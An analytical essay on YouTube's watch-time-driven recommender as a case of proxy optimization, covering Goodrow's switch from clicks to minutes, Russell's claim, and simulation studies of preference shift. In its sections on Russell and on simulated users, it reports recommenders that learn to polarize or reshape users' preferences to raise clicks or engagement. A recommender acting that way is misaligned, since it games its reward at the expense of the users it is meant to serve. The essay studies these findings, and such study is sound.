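# Cristos Goodrow's YouTube recommender as a case study in misaligned optimization

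## How watch time became YouTube's objective

Cristos Goodrow is an engineer who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011. Within about a year he had persuaded the company to rank videos by watch time, the amount of time people spend watching, and he then led a four-year drive to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. People who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users actually want, cite such recommenders as machines that optimize a measurable stand-in for what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that these systems also change their users. Goodrow has publicly answered that surveys and other feedback correct the stand-in. He also testified in 2026 at a Los Angeles trial about the harm social media does to young users, which provides a court record to compare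 with that answer.

### Recommenders and their proxies

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will respond to and chooses what to show them. YouTube's fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel beside the video a viewer is watching. In a 2021 essay on YouTube's official blog, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Goodrow wrote that recommendations bring in more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. Each time someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate videos and ranks them for that viewer using watch history, time of day and device, as YouTube's Todd Beaupré described it in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

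To rank videos, the system needs to give each one a score. The designers would presumably like that score to reflect how glad the viewer will be to have watched, but server logs don't record that. Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), write in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that they rarely get the "ground truth of user satisfaction" and work from noisy behavioural data instead. They call the task they train on a "surrogate problem". The more general term is proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want.

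Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimizes it hard. The blog post *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* applies the usual short form to YouTube: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy matches the goal in the situations that existed when somebody picked it, but optimization leads to new situations where the proxy is high, and in some of those the goal is not met. *Measure what you care about* (2015), on Seth's Blog, uses minutes spent on a website as its example. The owners want sales, or readers who act on what they read, but minutes are easier to count, and employees soon learn how to raise them.

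Covington and colleagues ran into a small version of the problem. Their training task was to predict the next video a user would watch. If a user has just searched for Taylor Swift, the safest predictions are the videos on the results page for that search, so a model given that search will fill the homepage with the results the user has just left. Those predictions do well on the training task but make a very poor homepage. The engineers fixed this by removing the order of events from the model's input. They could see the fault because they also ran live A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions of the system and the engineers compare what the groups do. But they compared click-through rate, watch time and other measures of engagement, so a fault in watch time itself, as a stand-in for satisfaction, would be much harder to spot that way.

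### From clicks to minutes

When Goodrow arrived, the proxy was views, which in practice meant clicks to start a video. His team had applied machine learning to recommendations and set it to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. The team then looked at what people were doing. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow gave the example of somebody searching for footage of a recent fight. The top suggestion has a picture of a big punch and a title about a knockout, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer gives up and tries another video, then another, and the system counts each attempt as a success.

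A click was reasonable evidence of interest until creators noticed that YouTube rewarded clicks and began designing thumbnails to attract them. Eric Meyerson, who handled YouTube's communications with creators, conceded in *YouTube Now* (2012) that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks whether or not viewers kept watching ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?").

In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leadership a proposal with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, tell the story in *Stretch*, chapter 14 of John Doerr's book on corporate goal-setting, *Measure What Matters* (2018). The email was milder than its subject line, proposing to raise watch time "all other things being equal". The idea was not wholly new. An engineer who worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011 recalled in WIRED's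 *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that increasing the time people spent on the site was already one of his main tasks. But Goodrow wanted time to become the measure of success for the whole company.

Optimizing for watch time made business sense, though the benefit came later. More viewing would bring more advertising, advertising money would attract more creators, and their videos would bring more viewing. In the short run the change would cost YouTube money, because it then ran ads only before videos, and people who stay with one video start fewer of them. In the long run, Business Insider explained, YouTube could place ads within videos and show more ads in total to viewers who stayed. Other video services reason the same way. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) treats recommendation as predicting viewing time because longer viewing leaves more room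 for display ads.

Staff at Google Search objected on principle. They had built Search to send people off the site to the best destination as fast as possible, and many of them saw it as heresy for a product to try to hold on to its visitors. Goodrow took six months to win the argument.

YouTube switched to watch time on 15 March 2012, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators called to say that something had broken. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos (misleading ones, Goodrow noted) and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people as ever were visiting and that watch time was climbing. Not all of the lost views were worthless clicks, since people who watch longer videos start fewer of them, good or bad. Still, the switch fixed a real fault, because a video with a false title can't easily hold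 a viewer for twenty minutes, even if it gets the click.

It is unclear whether viewers were more satisfied, because YouTube's evidence was mostly watch time, its new proxy for satisfaction. Meyerson reported that viewers were clicking less and watching more, and took the increase in watching as a signal that they were happier with what they had found.

### The bow tie

Goodrow used a hypothetical example to illustrate his disagreement with his colleagues from Search. A user types "How do I tie a bow tie?" and two videos match. One teaches the knot precisely in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. Which should YouTube rank first?

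The Search people picked the one-minute video, protesting that users had an event to get to. Goodrow picked the ten-minute one because he thought YouTube's job was to keep people engaged and "hanging out with us". He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes, or even two, of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

Earlier in the chapter, Goodrow argues that because attention is scarce, people who spend more of theirs on YouTube must be happier with the videos there. That is a claim about how people behave, and although it is plausible on average, it could be false for some videos or some viewers. In the bow-tie example, the phrase "by definition" makes the claim impossible to disprove. If being happier just means watching longer, no viewer could watch for a long time and be worse off for it, so there is no point in looking for one. Goodrow now treats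 watch time as the goal rather than as evidence of it. Goodhart's law is a reason to keep asking how far apart the measure and the goal have become, but that question makes no sense once they are defined as the same thing.

In Goodrow's own example, however, watch time and viewer happiness can clearly diverge. The user has asked how to tie a tie. Some of the seven minutes may be enjoyable, but some may be spent waiting for the knot, which wastes the viewer's time just as the extra clicks wasted the boxing fan's. The log records seven minutes either way. In the two-minute variant, someone who abandons the long video a fifth of the way through counts as happier than someone who watches the short one to the end and gets the tie tied.

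Goodrow replies that people who want only the knot will choose the short video. This is partly persuasive, since both videos appear in the search results. But viewers must be able to tell from a title and a thumbnail which video will help them, and they had just proved easy to mislead with titles. The reply is weaker still for the Up Next panel, where the viewer hasn't typed a request.

Goodrow says he made the case as stark as he could to win an argument inside the company. The chapter also doesn't use the definition consistently. Near the end, Wojcicki asks which of two videos makes you happier if you watch each for ten minutes. The question makes sense only if happiness and watch time are different.

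### Watch time inside the ranking model

The 2012 launch used older machine-learning tools. By 2016 YouTube had moved to neural networks, and Covington and colleagues explained how those networks used watch time. One network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates. Another scores the candidates, and the viewer sees the videos with the highest scores. The usual way to score them would be to estimate the chance of a click with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. YouTube changed the method to estimate expected watch time instead.

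*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which comes from work on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, sets out the algebra. Logistic regression deals in odds. If YouTube shows a video N times and viewers click k times, the odds of a click are k / (N − k), clicks over non-clicks, and training pushes the model's estimate towards that figure. YouTube's alteration was to weight each clicked showing by T, the time watched, while each unclicked showing keeps a weight of one. A click that leads to seven minutes of viewing now counts seven times. The odds that the model learns become

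(sum of all T) / (N − k)

Divide the top and the bottom by N, and this equals

E(T) / (1 − p)

where E(T) is the average watch time per showing, with a zero for every showing that nobody clicked, and p is the share of showings that led to a click. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds come out close to E(T). The Kuaishou paper puts YouTube's p at around 0.01, which makes the error about 1%.

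Some invented numbers for the two bow-tie videos show what the weighting does.

| | One-minute lesson | Ten-minute comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 60 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 7 |
| Plain odds of a click | 100/900 = 0.11 | 60/940 = 0.06 |
| Odds weighted by minutes | 100/900 = 0.11 | 420/940 = 0.45 |
| True average minutes per showing | 0.10 | 0.42 |

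The lesson gets far more clicks, but the comedy ranks first by weighted odds, which are about four times the lesson's. The lesson can never get more than one minute per click, so it would need about 309 clicks in 1,000 showings to match the comedy, five times as many as the comedy gets. The table doesn't show whether anyone learned the knot because the data don't include it.

*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* argues that ranking by watch time generally gives long videos an unfair advantage, even when they suit the user less well, and that the bias grows as the system trains on the viewing it has produced. Meyerson had told creators in 2012 that padding their videos wouldn't help, because viewers leave a video that drags and because YouTube was counting a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. These points can both be true, because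 a long video loses viewers if it is dull, but the watch time of even an excellent short video is limited by its length.

The Kuaishou paper split the training data by video length so that length would no longer distort the predictions of watch time. In a one-day live test with more than 15 million users in each group, the corrected model raised total watch time by 0.75% over the baseline. Likes, follows, shares and comments showed no significant change. The correction improved the estimate of watch time, and the app still ranked videos by it.

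### A billion hours a day

Google sets goals as "objectives and key results", which pair an ambition with the numbers used to judge whether a team has met it. At YouTube's leadership summit in Los Angeles in November 2012, the company's technical head, Shishir Mehrotra, announced its top objective, which was to reach a billion hours of watch time a day. Just before Mehrotra went on stage, Goodrow and a few others had settled on the end of 2016 as the deadline because they thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 sounded weird.

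An optimizer is anything that searches among options and keeps the ones that score higher on some measure. YouTube's ranking model was already an optimizer, and the billion-hour goal turned the engineering staff into a second one with the same measure. Engineers tested changes and gave watch time heavy weight in deciding which to keep. After the goal was set, Goodrow writes, "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". The company did accept some losses in watch time, as when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, but it first estimated the loss and built a consensus.

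This second optimizer could also reach things that the first could not. A ranking model can only reorder videos. The staff could redesign the product, and an internal slide from 2013 that Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, put before a US Senate subcommittee lists autoplay, queueing and resuming a half-watched video as ways to lengthen visits. (Rachel Lanier represented the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, so she chose her exhibits to make a case.)

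Goodrow's name appeared next to "one billion hours" at every weekly staff meeting, and he had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline. He checked the watch-time graph every day, even on holiday and when ill. In early 2014 YouTube was well behind schedule, and as late as July 2016 growth was still too slow. By then his engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and in 2016 they found around 150 of them. A 0.2% gain isn't trivial for the industry, since *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* puts the average gain from a new production algorithm at Kuaishou at about 0.1%. If each of the 150 changes gave exactly 0.2% and the gains compounded, they would add about 35% in a year, though no single change would have looked like a decision about YouTube's purpose.

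YouTube passed a billion hours of daily watch time one weekend in the autumn of 2016. Goodrow announced the milestone publicly in *You know what's cool?* (2017), saying it "represents the enjoyment" of the videos people make.

The size of the rise depends on the starting figure. Wojcicki and Goodrow call it tenfold. Slides from an internal presentation of 18 March 2013, which Lanier reproduced, give a starting level of 175 million hours a day and a required growth rate of 45% to 56% a year, which makes the rise a little under sixfold. A machine-made summary of a talk by Mehrotra, Greylock's *Blitzscaling 13* (2015), gives about 100 million hours a day when the company set the goal, which would make "tenfold" accurate. But Meyerson had already reported over 4 billion hours a month in 2012, or more than 130 million a day, before Mehrotra's announcement. The slides' figure also fits better with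 the growth of 50% a year that YouTube reported to Business Insider in 2015, since a tenfold rise in four years needs about 78% a year. Most likely "tenfold" was a round number or was counted from an earlier date.

Wojcicki inherited the goal and kept it, with reservations. She describes it as "a religion at YouTube" and so "black-and-white" that she feared it could do damage if nobody managed it properly. She writes that her job was to watch for nuances that others might miss, and she goes on to discuss one about growth. Daily watch time is the number of viewers multiplied by the average time each spends watching. YouTube had been doing well on time per viewer, which was easier to raise than the number of viewers. Wojcicki wanted more new viewers because, according to the company's research, they offered more potential than getting teenage boys to watch twice as much.

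## The argument that recommenders change their users

Critics use YouTube to make two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that watch time is the wrong target, because a system that maximizes it will neglect whatever watch time doesn't measure. The second is that a recommender can raise its score by changing its users. A better target would address the first problem but not the second. If YouTube scored videos by satisfaction instead of minutes watched, a system could still raise its score by making viewers easier to satisfy.

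### What watch time leaves out

In their 2019 forum essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon listed the YouTube homepage among systems that maximize easily measured quantities, such as clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. They estimated the loss across several platforms at a million years of healthy life every year. To get that figure, they assumed that a better recommender would improve each hour of use by 1%, which they called conservative but did not measure. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was weak.

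In reply to the essay, a Netflix engineer said that nobody had explained how to measure whether a recommender is aligned, and that people surely prefer YouTube's choices to random ones. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made the commenter watch more than intended.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the argument a mathematical form. In their model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but a constraint, such as finite attention, forces trade-offs among them. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any level chosen in advance, whichever attributes the proxy covers.

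The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Utility and the constraint rise continuously and strictly with every attribute, so cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for something the proxy counts.
- Moving too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
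- The proxy never changes.

The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (measured by watch time or clicks), quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A machine that maximizes only the watch-time attribute would raise it to 10 and leave nothing for the others, for a total of 10. If the proxy also covers engagement quality, those two attributes get about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1. The loss goes no further because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero frees nothing for the other attributes. The theorem's unlimited loss requires that lowering an omitted attribute keep freeing resources for the attributes in the proxy.

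The assumption of an unchanging proxy fits YouTube worst. YouTube gave up some watch time, for example, to stop recommending tabloid-style videos. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can do better. Their result assumes that the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions, and that each new proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that point. Utility then rises with each revision until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy. So the theorem is a reason to keep revising the target. The theorem also assumes that the person's utility function is fixed, which Stuart Russell's argument does not.

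### Russell's claim

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers social media algorithms that select content to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. He argues that the real solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than the obvious one of finding items the user likes, because the system can then show the user items they are likely to click. He says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to increase its own reward. Among the consequences he lists the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he allows that humans helped.

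Russell makes at least three claims: the system has an incentive to change its users, existing systems act on that incentive, and the effect has been large enough to change world politics. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two. The political claim needs by far the most evidence, since it requires recommenders to have changed very large numbers of people and to have mattered alongside the other causes of political change.

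A click-maximizing recommender gains when users click more. A user who predictably ignores everything produces no clicks, so predictability helps only insofar as it lets the system find something the user will click.

The passage does not mention YouTube, watch time or Cristos Goodrow, and the papers that take up Russell's argument don't name Goodrow either. The connection is an inference from a shared mechanism. Goodrow's system was rewarded for minutes watched instead of clicks, but its future reward still depended on what viewers would want later, which could depend on what it showed them now. Switching from clicks to minutes does affect which changes in viewers increase the reward. When minutes are rewarded, a viewer who acquires a taste for long videos increases it, whether or not that viewer's politics become more extreme.

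### When changing a user pays

The standard way to model this is a Markov decision process, in which a system makes a series of choices and each choice can affect the situation it faces next. The state is the user's preferences, the action is the item shown, and the reward is a click. A myopic system chooses each item for its immediate reward, while a long-horizon system considers the total reward over many later steps.

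Take an invented example. A moderate user clicks moderate items 30% of the time and extreme items 20% of the time. Each extreme item has a 10% chance of turning the user into a committed one, who clicks extreme items 60% of the time. If a system shows only extreme items, the chance that the user is still moderate at recommendation number t is 0.9^(t − 1), so the chance of a click is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9^(t − 1). Over N recommendations, the expected number of clicks is

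0.6N − 4(1 − 0.9^N)

Showing only moderate items earns 0.3N clicks over N recommendations. Over 50 recommendations, the extreme policy earns about 26 clicks against 15. Over six it earns slightly less than the moderate policy, 1.73 clicks against 1.80, and over seven it earns slightly more. The result depends heavily on how easily the user changes. If each extreme item had a 1% chance of converting the user, the extreme policy would earn only 14.2 clicks over 50 recommendations, and it would take 62 recommendations to earn more than the moderate policy.

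The first condition is that the system can change people's preferences quickly enough to increase total clicks within the period being measured. The second is that something must respond to the later clicks. A myopic system never starts changing preferences, because 20% is less than 30%. A long-horizon algorithm could find the extreme policy by itself, but so could an outer loop of testing and retraining. If engineers try both policies for 50 recommendations and keep whichever gets more clicks, they will keep the extreme one, although neither policy plans anything. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that most reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, devise new plans at all. He thought of them as repeating what had worked before, which would be enough to arrive at the extreme policy in this example.

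Preferences can also change without any such incentive. If moderate users clicked extreme items 35% of the time, a myopic system would show extreme items for the immediate clicks, and users would become committed anyway. This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender showed. It becomes preference manipulation when the system causes the shift because the shift raises its score. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe an unintended shift in which recommenders favour items that are already popular, people come to like what they see often, and users grow more alike and so more predictable.

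*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a test for the difference. It compares a system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. If any of their recommendations would differ, the original system is exploiting its influence over users; otherwise it is not. The myopic system in the 35% example passes because it would show the same extreme items in either world.

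### Planning ahead at YouTube

The 2016 ranking model estimated the watch time that would follow each showing of a video. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google and YouTube engineers, describes YouTube's existing policy as myopic because it scored videos by the engagement it expected immediately. Immediate engagement could include more than one video, since YouTube told creators in 2012 that it was counting a video's contribution to a whole viewing session. But the ranker used for most of the drive to a billion hours probably did not optimize over the days or weeks in which a person's tastes might change.

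Recommenders that optimized over longer periods came soon afterwards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that YouTube was already running. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning algorithm that increases the probability of a recommendation more when a larger reward followed it. In YouTube's system, the reward covered the 4 to 10 hours after the recommendation. But this system was only one of many that supplied candidates to the ranking model.

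The system learned from logs of videos that other recommenders had chosen, so the logs over-represented the videos those recommenders favoured. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to videos that the new system was more likely to choose than the old systems had been. The correction did not significantly change viewing time but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which they took as a sign of more enjoyment. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube recommending many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding such gains together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

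In each test the old and new systems had the same reward and horizon, so the gains came from better use of the data. These results therefore don't show how much planning ahead helped.

Ie and colleagues tested a longer horizon directly by replacing the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over a period of days, leaving its other predictions in place. For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users got the new rankings, and they spent significantly more time per session than users with the old ones. This is evidence that planning ahead increases the time people spend, but the reason is unclear. The system may have learned to find out what people liked by trying new topics, or it may have changed what they liked. Neither Ie and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report whether viewers' preferences changed. Engineers are still extending the approach.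 *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends Chen and colleagues' method by applying the correction across several recommendations in a row.

YouTube also had an outer loop throughout, which was its engineers' watch-time tests. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how such a loop can affect a myopic learner, meaning one trained only on immediate reward. In one experiment, the learner played a game in which cooperating lost it half a point now and gained it a full point on the next turn. A myopic learner should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced learners that almost never did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best.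 With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because the outer loop had selected for learners that gave up points now to gain more later, even though each learner's own training rule counted only immediate reward.

Even without an outer loop, one supposedly myopic algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperating now seemed to earn the points that cooperating earlier had produced. Designing an algorithm to maximize only immediate reward therefore does not reliably prevent behavior that increases later rewards.

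Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Showing users an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way changed interests more only when their accuracy was above 60%. The researchers wrote the effect on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify such an effect but not that real readers respond this way.

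YouTube's loop differed in important ways. Population-based training copies whatever a successful learner has learned, while YouTube's engineers kept or dropped particular changes. Chen and colleagues ran their tests for several days, so they would have missed a change that improved results only after months of altering users' tastes. The toy recommender was also scored on accuracy, which improves when unpredictable users leave, whereas a company that counts total hours would lose those users' hours.

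### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a long-horizon learner would learn to manipulate users without being programmed to. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The users were of five kinds, from strong left to strong right. A strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Seeing items from the opposing side made left- and right-wing users more likely to click their own side's items later, up to 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

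The algorithm, a simple form of Q-learning, learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what the user clicked. It then showed mostly right-wing items, although the user rarely clicked them. In the second half, it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to change their preferences. It followed the same stages with kinds of user that were absent from training.

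The strategy gained few extra clicks, however. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source got a similar number. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm converged on polarizing users every time they retrained it, even though a mostly harmless policy was almost as good. But the small advantage also means that the incentive was weak in a simulation designed to include it, and a real recommender would have to detect it among millions of videos. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract and shows what such a system can do, not how the behaviour would appear on a real platform.

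Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) found a larger gain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that would make the content they expected to see more rewarding. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one, scoring the items users chose by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a long-horizon recommender to do well on all three scores.

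| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users ended up choosing had about zero value by their original preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less. The system trained on all three scores stayed much closer to users' original preferences but had 30% less engagement than the long-horizon system, which would be a large loss for a company that depends on advertising.

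Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users. In that setup, users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so shifting users toward those preferences raised engagement. This may not be true of real platforms, and real people's preferences depend on much more than the content they expect to see.

### New information or new preferences

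Someone could accept that all of this is possible in principle and still doubt that it happens much today. Suppose YouTube shows a viewer a channel they have never heard of, and they then watch thirty of its videos. Their behaviour has changed, but they may have liked that kind of video all along without knowing where to find it. It makes sense for YouTube to recommend such channels, and most viewers would be glad of it. Russell's claim is stronger, because it implies that the system changes what people want even when they learn nothing new about what is available.

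The gain from changing people may also be too small for a system to detect amid random variation in clicks and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. This is a serious problem for an algorithm that must connect today's click with a video it showed weeks ago, but less so for live tests at YouTube's scale, where Chen and colleagues could detect a 0.07% rise in viewing time. A system can also gain from changing people's tastes while still serving their present ones.

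Viewing logs can't show whether a viewer has learned something or changed. Ashton and Franklin point out that once people have used an adaptive system for a while, it is impossible to know whether the system serves their preferences well or has altered those preferences to fit. Rising watch time is therefore not proof for YouTube that it is giving viewers what they wanted, or for Russell that YouTube changed them. Carroll and colleagues try to get an independent baseline by comparing with random recommendations, but this requires a model of how preferences would have developed otherwise. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

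## Goodrow's answer that satisfaction surveys correct watch time

Goodrow has defended YouTube's recommender at length at least twice, in a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast and in a September 2021 essay on YouTube's official blog. In both, he answers critics in general, and he does not seem to have replied to Russell directly. He mostly discusses whether watch time is the right target, not whether the system gains by changing its users.

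Goodrow told Fridman that the time someone spends on a video is related to the value they get from it but "may not be perfectly related". His example was a night of flicking through television channels and ending up watching the action film *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him about it the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed or read a book. In the essay, Goodrow writes that he has stayed up late watching random videos on YouTube when he could have been learning a language, and that "not all watchtime is equal".

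When Goodrow says that satisfaction surveys correct watch time, he gives up the claim in his bow-tie argument that people who watch for longer are happier by definition.

### Valued watch time

YouTube's correction starts with a survey that asks viewers to give a video they watched one to five stars. Time spent on the video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Since most people never fill in a survey, YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. To test the model, it compares the predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data. Shares, likes and dislikes also count, but their weight depends on the person. If someone shares everything, including videos they rate at one or two stars, the system gives their shares little weight.

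Suppose two videos would each hold a viewer for ten minutes, and the model predicts a 30% chance of a high rating for the first and an 80% chance for the second. Their watch time is equal, but their expected valued watch time is 3 minutes and 8 minutes, so the second ranks higher.

But minutes still count toward the score. A half-hour video with a 30% chance of a high rating scores 9 and beats both. The one-minute bow-tie lesson could earn at most one valued minute per click, even if every viewer gave it five stars. The comedy that people watch for seven minutes would beat it if more than one viewer in seven rated it highly. The correction therefore depends on how YouTube combines time with ratings, and Goodrow's essay gives no formula.

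### What the engineers published

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, gives more detail. It describes a ranking model that optimizes for several competing objectives at once. Tanaka, of the news company SmartNews, summarized these in slides as engagement (clicks and watching) and satisfaction (likes and shares).

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) builds on the REINFORCE system that Chen and colleagues described at YouTube by adding survey answers. The paper identifies its platform only as a large commercial one, but *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube's current ranking system uses a reward similar to the 2021 paper's satisfaction metric.

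Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues analyzed more than two million interactions with survey answers. People who gave higher ratings typically watched a larger share of the item, but people who watched the same share often gave very different ratings. Watching is therefore some evidence of satisfaction, and the surveys add information that the viewing logs lack.

The new system's reward was engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. Plain multiplication, as in the example above, reduced unsatisfying viewing but did not significantly increase satisfying viewing. The engineers got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance of a high rating fell below a threshold, which was 75% in the test they reported. Under that rule, the half-hour video scores nothing and the ten-minute video keeps its 8 points. The comedy scores only if the model predicts at least a 75%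 chance that the viewer will rate it highly. Length still raises the reward of a video that meets the threshold, but it can no longer make up for a low predicted chance of a high rating.

The engineers tested this for over a month against a version rewarded for engagement alone. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and viewers dismissed 3.03% fewer recommendations, although the engineers had not trained the satisfaction model on any of those signals. The changes are small, but they came from altering only one of the systems that supply candidates to the ranker. The test is the best published evidence for Goodrow's answer because it rests partly on what viewers reported.

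The ranking system that Wu and colleagues describe went live first on YouTube's watch page and then on the homepage and Shorts. It aims at satisfaction added up over a viewer's later watches as well as the current one. With a single objective, it orders videos by

p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

where the two probabilities are the chances that a viewer who reaches the video in the list will click on it or leave the page. The lift is the extra future satisfaction that the system expects if the viewer clicks instead of leaving. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but their overall measure fell by 0.46%. Viewers who leave one page often come back to YouTube through another, and a ranker that ignores this gives up some of what they would have enjoyed there.

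But the value of leaving includes only later viewing on YouTube, so going to bed, which Goodrow wished he had done, counts only if it leads to more satisfying viewing afterwards.

The system also has to keep several secondary objectives above set levels. Wu and colleagues don't say what these objectives are, and outsiders can't easily find out. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), which studied YouTube's rankings using viewers' sessions, notes that the researchers cannot observe the objectives behind those rankings.

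### Do value and watch time converge?

Goodrow also argues that YouTube has little to gain from videos that people regret. His main evidence is YouTube's decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, which the essay dates to 2015. In Doerr's book, Goodrow and Wojcicki report that this had reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, and that watch time then recovered and rose. The essay leaves out the early loss and reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos.

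The two accounts are compatible. Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube's experiments run from one week to several months. If a team had judged this experiment on watch time after three weeks, it would have dropped a change that was good for viewers and, eventually, for watch time. YouTube deserves credit for keeping the change despite the early loss.

One case can't show that value and watch time converge in general, though, and a company has a reason to publicize the cases where they do. If they always converged, YouTube wouldn't need surveys, because it could run longer tests of watch time instead.

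Goodrow could rely on the weaker claim that people eventually stop coming back to things they regret. He told Fridman that returning on another day is the simplest sign that someone found value. The claim is reasonable for a disappointing video or a misleading title, but less so for habits, since people often return every day to something they wish they did less.

Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied whether users also valued the tweets it chose. For each of 806 users in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.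 Users rated the ranking's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

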